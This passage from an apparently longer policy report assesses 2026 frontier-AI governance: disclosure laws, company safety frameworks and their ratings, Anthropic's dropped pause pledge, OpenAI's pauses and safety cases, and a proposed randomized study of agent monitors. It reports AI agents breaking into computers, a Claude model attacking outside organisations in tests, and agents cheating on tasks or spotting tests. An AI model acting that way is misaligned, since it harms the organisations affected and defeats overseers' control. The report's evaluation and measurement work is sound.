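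Huxiu adds that the main disclosure duties in these states still begin when a model is deployed. The states cover earlier work indirectly, by requiring annual third-party audits and assessments of the risks from a company's internal use of its models. An annual audit might have found that OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs in May, but probably not in time to prevent the breach in July.

A law that covers AI development achieves little if it defines harm narrowly. A California official concluded that the Hugging Face breach did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, even though the law has no general exemption for research before release. New York's RAISE Act has a shorter reporting deadline, but it will apply only to events that the law covers.

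Laws elsewhere may share the EU's difficulty. *Testbed Europe* (2026), from the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, classes the AI Act, South Korea's and Vietnam's laws, and proposals in Canada and Brazil as rules that treat AI as a product. A government that copies the EU's approach would do well to specify whether its duties begin with training, internal use or sale. Huxiu expects lawmakers to create a category of "quasi-provider" for companies that are still training or testing a model. These companies would have to monitor the model's written reasoning, isolate their test networks behind two barriers and report security incidents.

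### Whether divergent rules make anyone safer

Companies complain that each new law adds cost without adding safety, and some of their examples are good. A developer that sells in Europe and the United States has to report incidents under several definitions and deadlines, and a third report about the same event may protect nobody. Frequent amendments also make planning harder. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog describes the AI Act as a permanent experiment in regulation, and as less stable for that reason. A company that prepared for the high-risk rules to apply in August 2026 learned only that July that they had been postponed to December 2027.

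Supporters of legislation reply that nobody can enforce a voluntary promise, and events in 2026 strengthen their case. OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents that the AI Office found inadequate, and the office could then demand more. OpenAI had also signed the code of practice, yet it did not report the RubyGems incident. The Commission can fine a company that refuses its demands, while a company that does not answer a question in the OECD's questionnaire risks only its place on a list.

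Enforcement has not gone far, though. The Commission has told journalists that it has "everything in place" to enforce safeguards. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, calls the information requests a necessary first step but not enough by themselves. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, thinks the AI Office has the legal powers it needs but lacks political backing, money and technical expertise. Companies can therefore fairly object that they are already paying to comply with a law whose benefit is unproven.

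Much of the cost comes from duplication, which governments can reduce without giving up enforcement. The amended AI Act lets the Commission limit duties under the Act where EU product safety law already gives people equal or better protection from the same risks. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases. The maker of a medical device would then satisfy one set of requirements instead of two. Governments could also accept an incident report filed with another country's regulator if it contained the same facts and arrived by the earlier of the two deadlines.

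## What companies do in practice, and whether it reduces harm

Developers made the Seoul commitments before most laws on frontier models applied, and they have now had two and a half years to keep them. Outsiders can check fairly easily whether a company published what it promised, but it is much harder to find out whether this has made anyone safer.

### The record since Seoul

METR counts 20 signatories: the original 16 and four companies that joined after the summit. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 12 of the 20 had published a safety framework by December 2025, ten months after the original deadline: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. The other six (01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI,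 the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI) had not published a framework.

Sixty percent of the companies had therefore kept the promise that was easiest to check. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no public framework when the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) appeared in July. Mistral signed the EU code, so it may have given the AI Office an unpublished framework.

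Australia's Department of Industry warns that companies' implementation of the frameworks they publish can be mixed. The clearest example is xAI, whose draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests, without a model card, the document in which developers usually report test results. The final framework, published in August, omitted the thresholds.

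### How outsiders rate the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance. A firm promise ("we will") scores higher than a discretionary one ("we may consider").

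Scores for the 12 frameworks ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing provision for each criterion would score 54%, so developers could improve considerably by copying one another. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. None scored above 10% on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has identified yet, and seven scored zero on internal audit.

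Seven outside experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's index. They used 37 indicators, including some on test results, incidents, whistleblower protection and research on extreme risks, as well as frameworks. The highest possible score was 4.3, and the experts used evidence available up to 3 June 2026.

| Company | Signed at Seoul | Public framework | SaferAI score, 2025 | Index score and grade, July 2026 |
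|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | 34% | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | 33% | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | 20% | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | 21% | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | Not scored | 0.88 (D-) |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | Not scored | 0.87 (D-) |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | 16% | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | No | No | Not scored | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral AI | Yes | No | Not scored | 0.33 (F) |

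Both ratings rank Anthropic and OpenAI highest, but they disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI rates Meta slightly higher because Meta's framework describes threats in more detail and relies less on discretionary wording. The index also counts what companies do outside their frameworks, and there Google DeepMind is well ahead. Z.ai outranks xAI in the index even though xAI has a public framework and Z.ai does not.

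SaferAI scored the frameworks against a deliberately ambitious standard, so the low percentages, such as Anthropic's 34%, do not measure how safe a company is compared with an airline. SaferAI also examined only the text of each framework, so it could not tell whether a company did more or less than it had written. It disclosed that it had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third.

The index has other weaknesses. The Future of Life Institute cannot verify what companies disclose, and each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, which measures agreement with a policy more than safety. Some specific findings are more useful than the grades. No company had run an uplift study on the flagship model the reviewers examined, and OpenAI acknowledged that outside testers finished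 testing one model only after its own staff had used it widely for some time.

Nobody has checked whether companies with higher scores cause less harm. Stelling and colleagues state that the link between a better framework and lower risk is an assumption.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dates from September 2023. The company originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Anthropic dropped this promise on 24 February 2026.

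Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. The company often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end.

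The second reason was that governments had done little and had come to care more about competitiveness. The third was that a single company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND describes protecting model weights against the most capable states as "currently not possible". Semafor reported that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

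Anthropic's new policy separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company also publishes safety goals and grades its own progress towards them, but does not treat them as firm commitments. It promised to report on the risks from its models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute wrote that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the reviewers, said in the institute's summary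 that companies now plan to release systems even if doing so is demonstrably unsafe.

Anthropic's reasons are credible, but they don't fully answer the charge. The company writes that it knew in 2023 that it probably couldn't provide some of the later safeguards alone. A promise to pause is meant for that situation, so withdrawing it as the situation approached removed most of its value. Anthropic explained the change at length, as the Seoul text requires. But the Seoul promise to stop when no safeguard is adequate has no exception for competition, so a pledge that depends on what rivals do is weaker than the one made in Seoul.

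METR's *Published company policies* lists five versions of Anthropic's policy from 3.0 onwards, compared with four before February 2026. Anyone judging whether Anthropic kept to its policy therefore has to establish which version applied at the time.

### OpenAI's pauses and safety cases

OpenAI slowed or stopped some of its work several times in 2026, usually after something had gone wrong. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described how staff trying out a model built for long tasks had seen kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI said it paused access to the model and used the failures to build new tests.

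In August, after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company said its new safety measures were not simply a reaction to the breach. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic argued at the time that its own guardrails prevented the behaviour that might require such a pause. Claude's attacks on three outside organisations during tests are evidence against that argument.

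OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September, when a research model gained limited internet access, until 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. During the pause, it also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, but OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" once the company weighed this persistence against unauthorised behaviour, according to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*.

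OpenAI now wants a safety case before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. A developer can argue that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would contain it, or that it is unlikely to attempt harm. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI can hardly argue that its model lacks dangerous hacking abilities, so it has to show that its containment works or that its training has made the model trustworthy.

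A safety case is more useful than a list of test scores because the company has to explain why the results justify going ahead. But OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls such documents an "aspirational north star" and accepts that the company cannot yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. A nuclear operator usually has to convince a regulator, but if OpenAI's own managers write, review and approve the case, outsiders learn little from its approval.

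Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing". OpenAI chose when each pause began, which work it covered and when it ended. Still, the pauses show that a frontier developer can stop expensive work without a law or an agreement with its rivals.

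### Anthropic delays a training run

On 30 November, nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him attributing the delay mainly to the need to better protect model weights and improve alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as its developer intends. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" given that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

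Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated a much smaller effect in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026). In their model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Amodei was describing when one training run starts, not when dangerous capabilities arrive. Anthropic could make up much of the lost time because its smaller-scale research continues in the meantime.

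The estimate comes from a model of AI progress, not a measurement, and it does not cover the delay's stated purpose. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to prevent a theft of its weights, the delay could be worthwhile even if it postponed nothing. To judge that, outsiders would need to know what the company repaired before January and what it would have done if the repairs had taken longer.

Others doubt Anthropic's general direction. On 18 November, before Amodei's announcement, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories objected that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the February change, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). The signatories included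 the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

The delay answers part of this criticism, since Anthropic voluntarily accepted a commercial cost. The main objection remains, because the company still intends to train the model. Anthropic has shown some restraint without a binding promise, but competitors and governments cannot base their plans on restraint that it can end at any time.

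### Adoption, conduct and harm

Most of the available evidence concerns whether measures exist on paper. Such measures may not change how companies behave, and even those that do may not prevent any harm.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of 20 Seoul signatories published a framework | Adoption | Whether staff follow it |
| SaferAI's scores | Adoption, and how firm the promises are | Whether firmer promises reduce risk |
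| Reports under the Hiroshima code | Adoption, according to the companies | Whether the answers are accurate |
| Filters that Anthropic built to meet its own policy | Changed conduct | How much misuse they prevented |
| OpenAI's withdrawal of a model from its staff | Changed conduct | What the model would have done |
| Faults that developers fixed after government tests | Changed conduct | How much harm the fixes prevented |
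| Amsterdam's decision to abandon its welfare model | Changed conduct, and probably some harm avoided | How fairly caseworkers choose cases without it |
| Gray Swan's tests of cheating | How models behave in tests | The cause of the differences, and harm in real use |

There is some evidence that safety policies change what companies do. Anthropic reports that it built filters to block content useful for chemical and biological weapons in order to comply with its policy, and that it has applied the stricter safeguards to relevant models since May 2025. It also reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its first one. Anthropic is judging its own policy, and some of this might have happened anyway, but the company can trace the filters to a specific rule.

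There is almost no evidence that measures to govern AI reduce harm. The United Nations panel counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, including laws, codes, standards and voluntary commitments. It found that their real-world effectiveness is rarely measured. Some have no means of measurement, and others count only inputs, which would include the number of staff a company has trained. The panel describes the evidence of real-world effect as "thin" and warns that governance could become symbolic.

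The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), from the security start-up Gray Swan, records how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The rate was 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to a report in East Money.

These figures measure something closer to harm than a count of documents does, because an agent that cheats on a task may also break into a computer to finish it, as OpenAI's agents did. But they do not show that frameworks work. Google developed both a fairly well-behaved model and the worst one in the comparison, so differences between companies' frameworks cannot explain all the variation between models. OpenAI's low rate may reflect the changes it made after the summer, but showing an improvement would require testing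 its older models on the same scenarios. Some models may also have recognised the scenarios as tests.

### Why the effect is hard to measure

Serious incidents are rare, and there are few frontier developers. Suppose each developer has a 5% chance of a serious incident in a given year, and a good safety framework halves it. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs roughly n observations in each group:

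n ≈ 7.85 × (r₁ + r₂) / (r₁ − r₂)²

r₁ and r₂ are the rates without and with the framework. If they are 0.05 and 0.025, n is about 940 company-years, which the 12 companies with frameworks would take 78 years to accumulate. The study would also need an equally large group of companies without frameworks.

No such comparison group exists. Companies with detailed frameworks also tend to have the most capable models, the most users and the most attention from journalists. Anthropic and OpenAI lead both ratings, yet both disclosed serious breaches in 2026. The breaches might mean that frameworks are useless, but they might equally mean that these companies run more powerful agents, or that they look for faults and admit them. Companies also tend to introduce several measures at once. If a company improves its monitoring, network and training in the same month, nobody can tell which change helped.

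Companies also control most of the data and which incidents become public. Even complete records can be misleading, because a company that improves its monitoring may record more incidents while fewer take place. A regulator that judged companies by how few incidents they reported would therefore reward those that stopped monitoring for them.

### A study that could measure it

Researchers can partly avoid the problem of rare events by counting a more frequent event that can lead to harm. For AI agents, this could be an unauthorised action, such as deleting a customer's files or using a password unrelated to the task.

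Suppose a developer has built a monitor that blocks such actions. The developer randomly chooses half of its business customers to get the monitor in January and gives it to the other half in April. For three months, it can compare customers who have the monitor with those who don't. Because the choice is random, the two groups should otherwise be similar.

An independent team would define an unauthorised action and choose the method of analysis before the study began. The developer would have to log agents' actions in the same way for customers with and without the monitor, because otherwise incidents would be easier to find in the group that had it. Reviewers would then classify a random sample of the logs without knowing which customers had the monitor. The team would have the right to publish whatever it found.

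If agents take 20 unauthorised actions per 100,000 tasks and the monitor halves that rate, the formula gives about 235,000 tasks in each group. The real study would need more because tasks from the same customer resemble one another, but a large developer could manage it. Direct harm would be harder to study. If one task in 10 million causes a serious loss, detecting a halving of that rate would take about 470 million tasks in each group. Several developers would probably have to pool their data, and the team should at least check whether customers with fewer unauthorised actions also report smaller losses.

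Assigning safeguards against biological weapons at random would be wrong, because a single failure could kill many people. Random assignment is also impossible for measures that cover a whole company, such as a safety framework or a pause. For some legal duties, the EU has accidentally created an alternative, because its high-risk rules will apply to uses such as credit scoring eight months before they apply to products such as medical devices. Researchers could compare how error rates and complaints change in the two groups during those months. They should compare these changes rather than overall levels of harm, because the groups differ in many ways. They would need to start collecting figures well before the rules first apply in December 2027, since companies may not have kept comparable records from earlier.
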